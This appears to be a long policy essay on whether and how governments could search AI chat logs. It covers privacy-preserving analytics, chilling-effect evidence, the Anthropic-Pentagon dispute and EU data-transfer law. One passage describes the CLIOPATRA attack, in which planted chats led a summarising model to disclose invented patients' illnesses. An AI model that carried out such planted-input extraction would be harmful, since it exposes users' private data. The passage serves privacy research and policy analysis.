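Sometimes a government needs to know how common a kind of misuse is, but not who the users are. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests that governments ask AI companies for figures on use by sector, region and purpose. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies.

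*Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of chats without people reading them. One model answers a question about each chat, such as what the user wants, and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few chats or users. Other models then describe each remaining group and check the description for personal information.

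Outside researchers have begun to use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They chose the questions but received only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations.

A government could use such counts to estimate base rates, but the estimates might be too high. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". A badly worded question can also put harmless chats into an alarming group, and the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the chats.

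Rare crimes would require a much larger sample. If the 200 plotters in the earlier example chatted as often as everyone else, a sample of 250,000 conversations would probably include none of theirs. Even the 100,000 scammers would account for only about 25 conversations, which the tool would hide if it required at least 50 in each group.

Summaries can also reveal private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting chats that Clio would group with a target's. The planted chats led the summarising model to disclose the target's details. The targets were invented patients. The researchers knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and recovered the illness from up to 65% of the targets' chats with almost no wrong answers. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more chats.

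Before Anthropic published its pilot results, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from them and failed. Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because an attacker would not know a study's question or dates in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could have that information. A government would have it too, because it would write the question.

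### Adding noise to published counts

Even plain numbers can reveal information that a company meant to hide. In an example from Anthropic, a company reports that 70% of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium, and it hides the last category because it is too small. Anyone can work out that exactly one conversation showed high frustration.

Differential privacy limits what people can deduce in this way by adding random noise to the results. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if the following holds for any set of results *S* and any two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data:

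Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Pr means probability, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. At an ε of 0.1, including one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10%. With the usual kind of noise, a published count of users would then be within 30 of the true number 95% of the time. An error that size hardly matters for a count of 100,000 but makes a count of 12 almost meaningless. Each further question weakens the protection, so someone has to limit how many are asked.

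*Urania* (2025) applies this guarantee to summaries of chats, so users' privacy no longer depends on a model removing every personal detail. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used the method to study prompts for Nano Banana, Google's image generator. But differential privacy cannot help a government find a suspect, because it is designed to hide whether any particular person is in the data.

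### Hardware that runs only approved code

Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. They can also prove to outsiders which program they are running. A government could run an approved search program inside such a processor, where it would read every log and release only the results its code allows.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like this that Google uses for its own statistics. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A separate service, also on secure hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the code, and the device uploads nothing unless a public log lists the software. A small language model has sorted transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic inside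 the hardware, which releases only totals with added noise.

A search for suspects would have to release accounts instead of noisy totals, so it would lose one of the system's main protections. The hardware is also imperfect, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that someone might learn about the data from the length of encrypted files or the time a program takes. Their design also assumes that the chip maker and the company running the system do not work together, but a government might be able to compel both to cooperate.

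In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. It broke the same types of protection that Google's system uses. An attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not the company that owns the data centre or a government that can enter it. Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms in *Beyond Training* as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

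### A record of every search

Each search should leave a record that nobody can secretly alter. Software can give every entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The agency, the company and an inspector can each keep the latest fingerprint, so none of them can change the record without the others being able to detect it.

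This would not reveal searches that the system never recorded, like those that FBI agents ran with the filter described earlier, so the software would have to withhold results until it had recorded the search. Google's system can already do something similar by releasing a result only after it has updated its record of how often the data has been used.

### Which method suits which search

Private set intersection is enough to look up the hacking group's addresses. Finding an unknown attacker requires a classifier, which will produce false alarms whether it runs on ordinary servers or secure hardware.

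| Method | Finds exact identifiers? | Interprets free text? | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | Yes | No | Identifiers on both lists | Misses new addresses |
| Classifier run by the company | Not its purpose | Yes | Flagged accounts | False alarms |
| Clio-style summaries | No | Yes | Descriptions and counts of groups | Can mislead or leak details |
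| Differential privacy | No | Only with a model that sorts the text | Noisy counts | Useless for small numbers |
| Secure hardware | Yes | Yes, if it runs a classifier | Whatever the approved code releases | Physical attacks and indirect leaks |

### Secret selectors and secret code

Without private set intersection, the agency would have to tell the company whom it suspects. US banks receive names from the Treasury and have to keep them confidential, but an intelligence agency may be unwilling to share a list of foreign spies with a company that has staff in many countries. Private set intersection solves this problem for addresses, but classifiers are harder because a description of what a weapons designer would ask may itself be secret. The NNSA wrote a description it could share, though leaving out the most sensitive signs may make a classifier less accurate.

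The other option is for the company to run code it cannot read. That code might contain a security flaw or search for the government's critics. Secret code would also undermine the main reason for trusting a system like Google's, which is that outsiders can inspect the code. A reasonable compromise is to publish the program and encrypt only the selectors. Anyone could then confirm that the search stops at 50 matches, and an approver with a security clearance could check the addresses.

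A classifier's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and an approver would learn very little from reading them. The approver would have to test the classifier on sample chats, including lawful political ones, to see what it flags.

American companies might also object on free speech grounds. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that forcing cloud companies to write tools for decrypting customers' data would probably be unconstitutional compelled speech. Lu considers it safer to require routine usage figures than subjective assessments. An order to build a classifier that judges users' intentions would be closer to requiring a subjective assessment. The government could supply the software, but a court might still treat the company as the government's agent, as with the scanning laws discussed earlier.

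### Is it still a search of everyone?

A privacy-preserving search still processes the data of people under no suspicion. Root (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, makes this point about the warrant in *Chatrie*, which required Google to search every user's location history to find the few people near a bank. The Supreme Court noted that more than 500 million people had turned on location history. The defendant, Chatrie, argues that the warrant's first step was a "general warrant", the kind of open-ended search that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Court left that argument for the lower court to decide.

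Supporters can reply that people lose very little privacy if a computer compares their coded address with a list and nobody learns the result. American law gives this argument some support. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court let police walk a drug-sniffing dog around a lawfully stopped car even though they had no reason to suspect drugs, because the dog would reveal only something illegal. A match with a known hacker's address is less conclusive, since having a ChatGPT account is legal, but it exposes little about anyone else.

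The argument is much weaker for classifiers. They process the contents of everyone's private conversations, and many of the chats they flag will be lawful. Encryption and secure hardware can keep unflagged chats from human readers, but the same equipment could be used to search for protest organisers if someone approved the query. People may mind the search even if it never flags them.

### Speed and cost compared with copying

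A government with its own copy of the logs can search them quickly, as Treasury analysts do with SWIFT data. If the logs stay with several AI companies, an agency has to run the same search at each one. Searching for a list of addresses this way might take hours if the software were already in place.

New questions about the meaning of chats would take longer. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers began in February 2026 and led to published results in August. The company called the pilot slow and resource-intensive, partly because of its privacy reviews. A government could prepare and test a few standard searches in advance, so that in an emergency the approver would need to check only the new selectors.

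Interpreting text costs about the same wherever the logs are. If a billion users had an average of 100 stored chats each and a classifier cost a hundredth of a cent per chat, one search of all the chats would cost $10 million. Adding the classifier to the checks that companies already run on new chats would cost less, but it would not search old ones. Leaving the logs with the companies saves the government from storing and protecting a second copy, but it would probably have to pay the companies for their work, as the NSA did under the phone records program.

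An agency also cannot search logs that the company has deleted, though a government copy might still contain them. The agency could limit this loss by asking the company to preserve an account's logs as soon as a search flags the account, while everyone else's logs expire as usual.

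## What access costs users in privacy and candour

A government with access to usage logs could learn things that users have told nobody else. Users who know about the access may also become less candid, and might stop asking about an illness, a legal problem or a violent thought that frightens them, even if no official ever opens their chats. There is good evidence that chats contain secrets, but the evidence that surveillance makes people hold back is weaker and mostly concerns web searches and encyclopedia reading in 2013.

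### What people tell chatbots

People mainly use ChatGPT for practical guidance, information or help with writing, according to an analysis of 1.1 million conversations cited in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Only 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection, but that is still 19 million of every billion messages, and it leaves out the secrets people reveal during ordinary tasks.

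*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied real conversations with commercial GPT models and found information that could identify someone in 48% of translation chats and 16% of code-editing chats. A person who wants a medical letter translated, for example, has to paste in the letter. The study also found detailed sexual preferences and drug habits, which would remain in the text if only names and addresses were removed.

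About half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports from the same survey that one in five chatbot users asks for medical advice, which would be roughly 25 million adults. In a survey of 1,000 people by the law firm Kolmogorov Law, 56% of AI users said they sought legal advice from chatbots, according to KEYT's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution*. In the same survey, 34% admitted sharing confidential business or personal information, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *A New Survey Highlights Risks of Using AI for Legal Advice* (2025). The firm has an interest in showing that chatbots are a risky substitute for lawyers.

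Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not a person. One respondent in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) cries to it "instead of bothering my husband", and another tells it about "the ills I have done". DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. Among parents with children at home, the figure was 43%. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and runs its own chatbot service, so it benefits from alarming results, but these results are plausible given what people disclose elsewhere.

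Only 25% of respondents to DuckDuckGo's survey knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. Much of users' current candour may therefore depend on their not knowing who can read what they write.

### Wikipedia reading after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers published Edward Snowden's documents about PRISM, the NSA program that collects data from internet companies under Section 702. The sudden publicity let researchers compare people's behaviour before and after they learned about the surveillance.

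In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the June 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards.

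An average cannot show whether readers left suddenly or had been drifting away for a year. Penney therefore fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

views in month *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × *A* + β₃ × *M* + error

*A* is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, and *M* is the number of months since the leaks. β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ is the change in the trend after that. Penney left out the article on Hamas because its readership soared during two wars in Gaza. For the other 47 articles, β₂ was a loss of about 694,000 views, or nearly 25% of the total for May. Monthly views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the leaks and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

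Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that June, so Penney compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to worry readers with articles on related but safer subjects. He then repeated some calculations, correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months.

| English Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 | Drop after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% | 25% |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | 7% |
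| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | Not given |
| All articles | 15% | Not given |

Views of the terrorism articles fell about 11 percentage points further than views of Wikipedia as a whole, which is probably a better estimate of the effect than 25%. But the comparison with the domestic security articles is less clear than Penney suggests. He describes their 19% drop as statistically insignificant, but his appendix reports a *p*-value of 0.010, normally considered significant. The difference between the two groups is convincing only after the correction.

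News may explain part of the drop. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* reports that monthly views of the terrorism articles had climbed from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before the leaks, then returned to 2.2 million within two months. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so some readers may have lost interest in terrorism by the summer. A loss of interest would not easily explain why views later fell below 2 million. Penney also could not tell whether people read about the same subjects on another site.

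### Google searches and contrary evidence

For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker chose 282 Google search terms, partly from Homeland Security's list, and asked people to rate whether each term might get them into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. They then compared weekly search volumes in 2013 for the United States and its ten largest trading partners.

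In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker says that American searches for terms that seemed likely to get people in trouble with the government fell by about 5%. Abroad, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". Marthews, who runs an advocacy group, had thought there might be an effect, but Tucker had suspected there would be none.

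The data came from Google Trends, which publishes an index based on samples of searches instead of counts. The same request can give different numbers on different days, and a term's score can fall because people searched more for other things. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, by Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, identifies substantial problems with the validity and reliability of research that uses these data. A change of 5% is small enough for such problems to matter.

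*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* studied American searches on Microsoft's Bing and other web use, and found little lasting change. The share of people searching for "privacy" barely changed, and the birth of a British prince that July attracted far more searches than the surveillance. Tor, a tool that hides what people do online, gained at most 15,000 American users before interest faded.

These results contradict the other two studies less directly than they seem to, because someone can stop looking up dirty bombs without installing Tor or reading a privacy policy. In a later survey by Pew Research Center, 11% of respondents reported avoiding search terms that might attract scrutiny, and 13% reported avoiding certain terms in online messages. Together, the studies suggest that publicity about surveillance reduced reading and searching on sensitive subjects by perhaps 5% to 10%, for an unknown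 length of time.

### Would AI users hold back?

No published study appears to have measured whether people change what they tell chatbots because a government might read it. The closest research records worries and intentions. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Nine of them worried about government access to conversations on subjects such as abortion. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), one person feared "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction".

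Some users say they have changed their behaviour, though for other reasons. A woman interviewed for *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) found ways to avoid banned words when she talked to an AI boyfriend on the Chinese app Soul. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reports that more than half of users surveyed by the chatbot app ChatOn said they avoided sharing sensitive personal details. The survey did not tie their caution to government access.

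*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports an experiment in which 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 short scenarios, with details such as content, purpose and consent chosen at random. The experiment measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Users were more willing to accept disclosure to third parties if they had consented and the company had removed identifying details. A government looking for suspects could not meet either condition.

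The effect on chatbot use could be larger than the effect on Wikipedia use, because a chat reveals more about a person than a page view does. It could also be smaller, because many people now depend on chatbots for work. If people did use chatbots less, not all of them would be harmed. Zhao and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks. The two-week group became less lonely, and some described asking other people for help instead. But they were mostly giving up help with everyday tasks, whereas someone who has told a chatbot about an addiction because they could not tell their family may end up telling nobody.

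AI companies could measure the effect without reading individual chats. They could count conversations about suicidal feelings, abortion or drug use before and after a well-publicised event, such as the release of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs on 8 December, and compare any change with the change in conversations about cooking. A government could ask for such counts before and after a scheme began.

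If users became less candid, the logs would also be less useful to investigators. Careful criminals would be among the first to stop confiding in a chatbot, and so would frightened people who might have accepted help.

### Using chats for new purposes

An analyst searching chats for terrorists would constantly come across evidence of drug use, unpaid tax, abortions and immigration status, and other agencies would have good reasons to ask for it. The FBI's improper searches for protesters and political donors show that staff can also use data for more than its permitted purpose without any change in the law.

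In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) describe how a chat's purpose can change within one case. A user writes to get an answer, the company reads the message to prevent harm, and a prosecutor may later use it to convict the user. Cheon and colleagues argue that each step needs its own justification, so a good reason to warn the police does not necessarily justify prosecution.

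In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic found the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Officers had an obvious reason to find out whether she was dangerous, but whether the message should be a crime is a separate question, because she sent it to software and not to the people it threatened. If users learn that a frightening message can lead to a conviction as well as a police visit, those who want help have more reason to keep quiet.

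### Theft and abuse of a central store

A government copy of the logs would attract foreign spies and blackmailers. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The forms asked about drug use, debts and mental health treatment. If DuckDuckGo's 32% figure applied to a stolen database covering 100 million AI users, about 32 million of them would have told an AI something they had kept from people they trusted, though some would have deleted those chats.

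Staff with legitimate access are also a risk. In 2013, the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners. That is few for a large agency, but the count includes only the cases the agency caught. Chats would tempt a jealous employee more than phone records would, because they might show why a partner was thinking of leaving.

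DuckDuckGo points to several leaks from AI companies that exposed users' names, addresses and chats. A central copy of the logs adds another target, and it combines data that a thief would otherwise have to steal from each company separately. Leaving the logs with the companies avoids this added risk, though someone could still misuse the system used to search them.

### Experts whose normal work looks suspicious

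False alarms cluster among people whose work involves dangerous subjects, so a small group could receive a disproportionate share of them. Suppose a search flags 0.1% of a billion innocent users, as in the earlier example, and a million of the billion are security researchers, biologists or reporters who cover extremism. If the search flagged 10% of these specialists, they would receive 100,000 of the million false alarms, or 10% of the total, despite being only 0.1% of users.

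Even an alarm that a reviewer soon dismisses can harm the user. A security researcher may have to explain a client's confidential test, and a foreign biologist may worry about a visa. A reporter's chats could expose a source, for example if the reporter had pasted in a leaked document to check a translation. Other sources may then stay away, even if the reporter is never arrested. O'Neal (2015) reviewed studies of American surveillance after the September 2001 attacks and found that some groups had substantially changed how they worked.

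The government could keep a list of vetted experts and treat the alarms triggered by their AI use differently. This would help a virologist at a large university more than a student, a freelance journalist or a self-taught hacker who reports flaws to companies. It would also make misuse by the listed experts harder to detect. The FBI concluded that an Army biodefence scientist, who would have been on any such list, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

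### Reading everyone's chats used to be impossible

Surveillance once required many people to watch, listen and read. Marthews and Tucker point out in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that even East Germany kept files on only just over a third of its population. Computers later made it cheap to store messages and search them for keywords, but someone still had to read the results to understand them.

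A language model can now read the logs, so an official no longer has to guess which words a suspect would use. The official could search for people who seem angry enough to hurt someone and, the next day, use the same software and staff to search for people who seem likely to organise a strike.

In the earlier example, a classifier could search 100 billion stored chats for $10 million. Human reviewers spending one minute on each chat would need about 1.7 billion hours. That would take more than 800,000 full-time staff a year and cost $83 billion at $50 an hour. No agency could do this, so without classifiers most people's messages would go unread even if the government stored them all.

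The effort of reading records used to protect people whatever the law said. Laws that control who may collect records, but barely regulate how an agency may analyse them, implicitly relied on that protection. Once reading takes little effort, a government has to set a legal limit on how many people's chats it may analyse and for what purposes. Counting searches is no longer enough, because one search can cover everyone.

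### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic clashed over whether a company may forbid the use of its models for mass surveillance. Anthropic's terms for national security customers banned using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before his deadline. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

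*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, with one judge dissenting. A court in California had reached a different result on a parallel designation. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The September ruling stands for now, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

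The dispute is about how the government may use Claude, not whether it may see users' chats. It does not show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance. But "any lawful use" would include any analysis of Americans' data that the law permits, and the law sets few limits on analysis. A company's terms are a weak substitute for legal limits, since the government can buy a model from a competitor. The dispute may also make other companies that depend on federal contracts less willing to resist demands for their logs.

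### How much of the loss is new?

Companies already scan chats and have staff read the ones their software flags. Government access adds relatively little to this intrusion if officials receive only cases that a company has already reviewed, but much more if they choose what to look for, since they can also arrest or deport the people they find. Among DuckDuckGo's respondents, 48% had no trust at all in the government to protect their data, compared with 39% for large AI companies.

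Crime victims also have rights, including a right to privacy, which hackers violate when they steal identity records or medical files. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had failed to protect a 12-year-old boy because its law gave police no way to identify the person who had posted a sexual advertisement in his name. The ruling strongly supports letting police obtain the records behind a known crime. It gives much less support to searching everyone's logs, because the benefit to victims would then depend on how many crimes the search would prevent that companies and targeted orders would miss, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

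A narrow public scheme might intrude less than current arrangements. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None disclosed the specific facts that lead it to report a user, or whether it tells the user afterwards. A law could set the threshold for reporting, require a count of reports and give wrongly reported people a way to object. People might also react less strongly to rules debated in public than they did to the secret program leaked in 2013, although no study has compared the two.

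This argument works only if the scheme replaces informal cooperation. Otherwise, users would face the new searches as well as the old disclosures. A law creating the scheme would therefore have to close or restrict the other routes to users' chats, except in emergencies.

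## What access costs in foreign trust

Probably about four-fifths of the people who use American AI models live outside the United States. ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, while roughly 130 million American adults use any chatbot. Users abroad cannot vote for the officials who would search their logs, and American law gives them fewer ways to object than it gives Americans.

When a government can access AI usage logs, foreign courts can stop personal data from flowing to that country's companies, and foreign customers can buy elsewhere. The EU's highest court has already struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States because of American surveillance. The loss of customers is much harder to find in companies' results.

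### Why foreigners have less protection

In 1990, the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Lower courts have since let the government collect messages from foreigners abroad without a warrant, even when American companies store the messages.

Foreigners' legal protection is much closer to Americans' in ordinary criminal cases than in intelligence work. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the Stored Communications Act protects an American provider's customers whatever their nationality. If the Act covers chatbots, detectives need a warrant for a German's chats just as they do for an American's. But Section 702 lets intelligence agencies choose foreign targets without a judge's approval.

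### The Schrems rulings

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, for example, needs a legal basis to send a German user's chats to its American parent. The simplest basis is an adequacy decision, a European Commission finding that another country protects data well enough. Without one, companies can sign standard contractual clauses, Commission-approved terms that commit the recipient to protecting the data.

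After the Snowden leaks in 2013, an Austrian law student named Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. His case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its 2015 judgment, *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (Schrems I), struck down Safe Harbour, the adequacy decision that had covered American companies since 2000. The court held that another country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical, and that the Commission had never found that American law met this standard.

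The court also said that a law giving authorities access "on a generalised basis to the content of electronic communications" compromises the essence of the right to private life. It said a law that gives people no legal way to see, correct or erase their data compromises the essence of the right to judicial protection.

Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government can usually justify a limit on privacy by showing that it is necessary and proportionate, but not if the measure destroys the essence of the right. A program that gave a government bulk copies of AI chats might therefore be unlawful even if there were evidence that it had stopped several attacks.

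President Obama had already responded to the leaks in January 2014 with a directive, PPD-28, that told intelligence agencies to take foreigners' privacy into account. In 2016, the EU and the United States replaced Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. The CJEU's *Facebook Ireland and Schrems*, or Schrems II, struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020 for several reasons:

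- Section 702 set no clear limits on the surveillance of foreigners, and the surveillance court did not check whether agencies had chosen individual targets properly.
- PPD-28 allowed agencies to collect data in bulk on its way to the United States, without review by a judge.
- Europeans could not enforce the directive in court.
- The ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state, had no particular protection against dismissal, and had no clear power to give intelligence agencies binding orders.

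The court upheld standard contractual clauses but made them harder to rely on, because a contract between two companies does not bind a government. The European company must check whether the other country's law lets the recipient keep its promises. If it does not, and extra safeguards cannot fix this, the company or a regulator must stop the transfer. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' Facebook data to the United States under such clauses.

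### Executive Order 14086 and the review court

President Biden responded to Schrems II in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, the *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (White House, 2022). The order recognises that everyone has "legitimate privacy interests", regardless of nationality. It allows agencies to collect signals intelligence (information from communications and other electronic signals) only for listed purposes, and only when the collection is necessary and proportionate.

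The order also lets foreigners complain. A German, for example, would send a complaint to a German data protection authority, which would pass it to the US government. As the PCLOB explains, an officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates whether an agency broke the rules and, if so, decides on a remedy. The Data Protection Review Court can then review that decision.

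The person does not have to prove that an agency collected their messages, which would be almost impossible with secret surveillance. But they never find out whether it did, because the final answer states only that the reviewers either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

Despite its name, the review court is part of the executive branch. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that ordinary federal courts hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury, which would have excluded many Europeans. The government instead created the review court through the executive order and a Justice Department regulation. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government for fixed terms, does not supervise their daily work, and may remove them only for reasons such as misconduct.

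In September 2025, the PCLOB announced that intelligence agencies had updated their policies and procedures to comply with the order. That finding came from a staff report, *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (PCLOB, 2025), and is better evidence of what the rules require than of what analysts do.

### The 2023 framework and the Latombe case

The European Commission accepted these changes and adopted a third adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

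Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, refused on 3 September 2025. According to eucrim, it found that the order gave the review court's judges enough protection from political influence. According to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*, the General Court also held that agencies did not need an independent body's approval before collecting data in bulk, as long as judges could review the collection afterwards.

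The CJEU's *Sentencia del Tribunal General en el asunto T-553/23* (2025) explains that the judges confirmed that American data protection was adequate when the Commission adopted its decision. They therefore did not decide whether it was still adequate in 2025. EU Law Analysis (2025) argues that this departed from earlier rulings, which had considered the law and facts at the time of the appeal.

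Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the judges do not make them independent, and that a body created by the executive is not a tribunal "established by law". He also objects to bulk collection without prior approval and to the president's power to secretly add purposes for it. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

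### The loss of independent overseers

In January 2025, President Trump removed three Democratic members of the PCLOB, leaving it with one member. The attorney general is supposed to consult the board when choosing judges for the review court, and the Biden order calls for the board to review the complaints process each year. One member and a staff can still publish reports, but they are a weaker check than the bipartisan board the Commission had in mind in July 2023.

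Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that their removal was unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). LeBlanc could have stayed until 2028 (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the order while the government appealed, and the full court declined to reconsider the suspension (MLex, *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings*, 2025). In November 2026, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) was still urging the courts to protect the board.

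The framework suffered a second setback on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that American companies make under the framework. The same day, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, published a response. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the framework has lost its legal foundation and that the president could change the order behind the review court at any moment.

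Christakis and colleagues disagree that *Slaughter* ended the review court's independence. They read the ruling as stopping Congress from protecting certain officials against dismissal, but still allowing the executive to bind itself with its own regulations. The Supreme Court also left open whether its reasoning applies to officials who act as judges. Christakis and colleagues are probably right, but their argument depends on the order and the regulation staying in force. The attorney general would have to go through a public process to repeal the regulation, which would at least give Europeans some warning.

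EU regulators are less confident than the Commission. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (31 July 2026), Talus asked the Commission, on behalf of the EU's data protection authorities, to examine whether the ruling affects the framework. In November, a Commission official told a conference that the assessment was continuing but that the ruling mainly concerned companies' conduct, not government access. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Skadden says that the Commission is unlikely to repeal the framework but that the Court of Justice could strike it down. Schrems was drafting a new challenge but had not filed it. The framework remains in force for now, and companies can lawfully use it.

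### What a log-access program would have to satisfy

Christakis and colleagues point out that the effect of any future defeat in court would depend heavily on the reason for it. If the court annulled the framework because the FTC is no longer independent, companies could switch to standard contractual clauses. If it found that American agencies have too much access to data, the clauses would be vulnerable too, since they cannot prevent that access.

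A program for searching AI logs would count as government access, so it could help bring down the framework for thousands of companies that have nothing to do with AI, such as payroll firms and hotel chains.

Under the Schrems rulings, the law creating the program would have to define whose logs the government may obtain and when. Access would have to be strictly necessary, and foreigners would need to be able to complain to an independent body with the power to order their data deleted. The existing review court handles complaints about signals intelligence, so it might not hear complaints about searches by police or a civilian AI agency.

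The Court of Justice has not ruled on AI logs, but its earlier decisions suggest how the main kinds of access would fare.

| Kind of access | Likely result under EU law |
|---|---|
| Targeted order for one user's chats | Acceptable if a judge approves it and the user has a remedy |
| Search at the provider for known hackers' addresses | Defensible if an independent body checks the addresses |
| Reverse search for a prompt | Depends on how many innocent people it identifies |
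| Classifier run over everyone's chats | Doubtful, especially as a permanent measure |
| Bulk transfer of chats | Very hard to defend |

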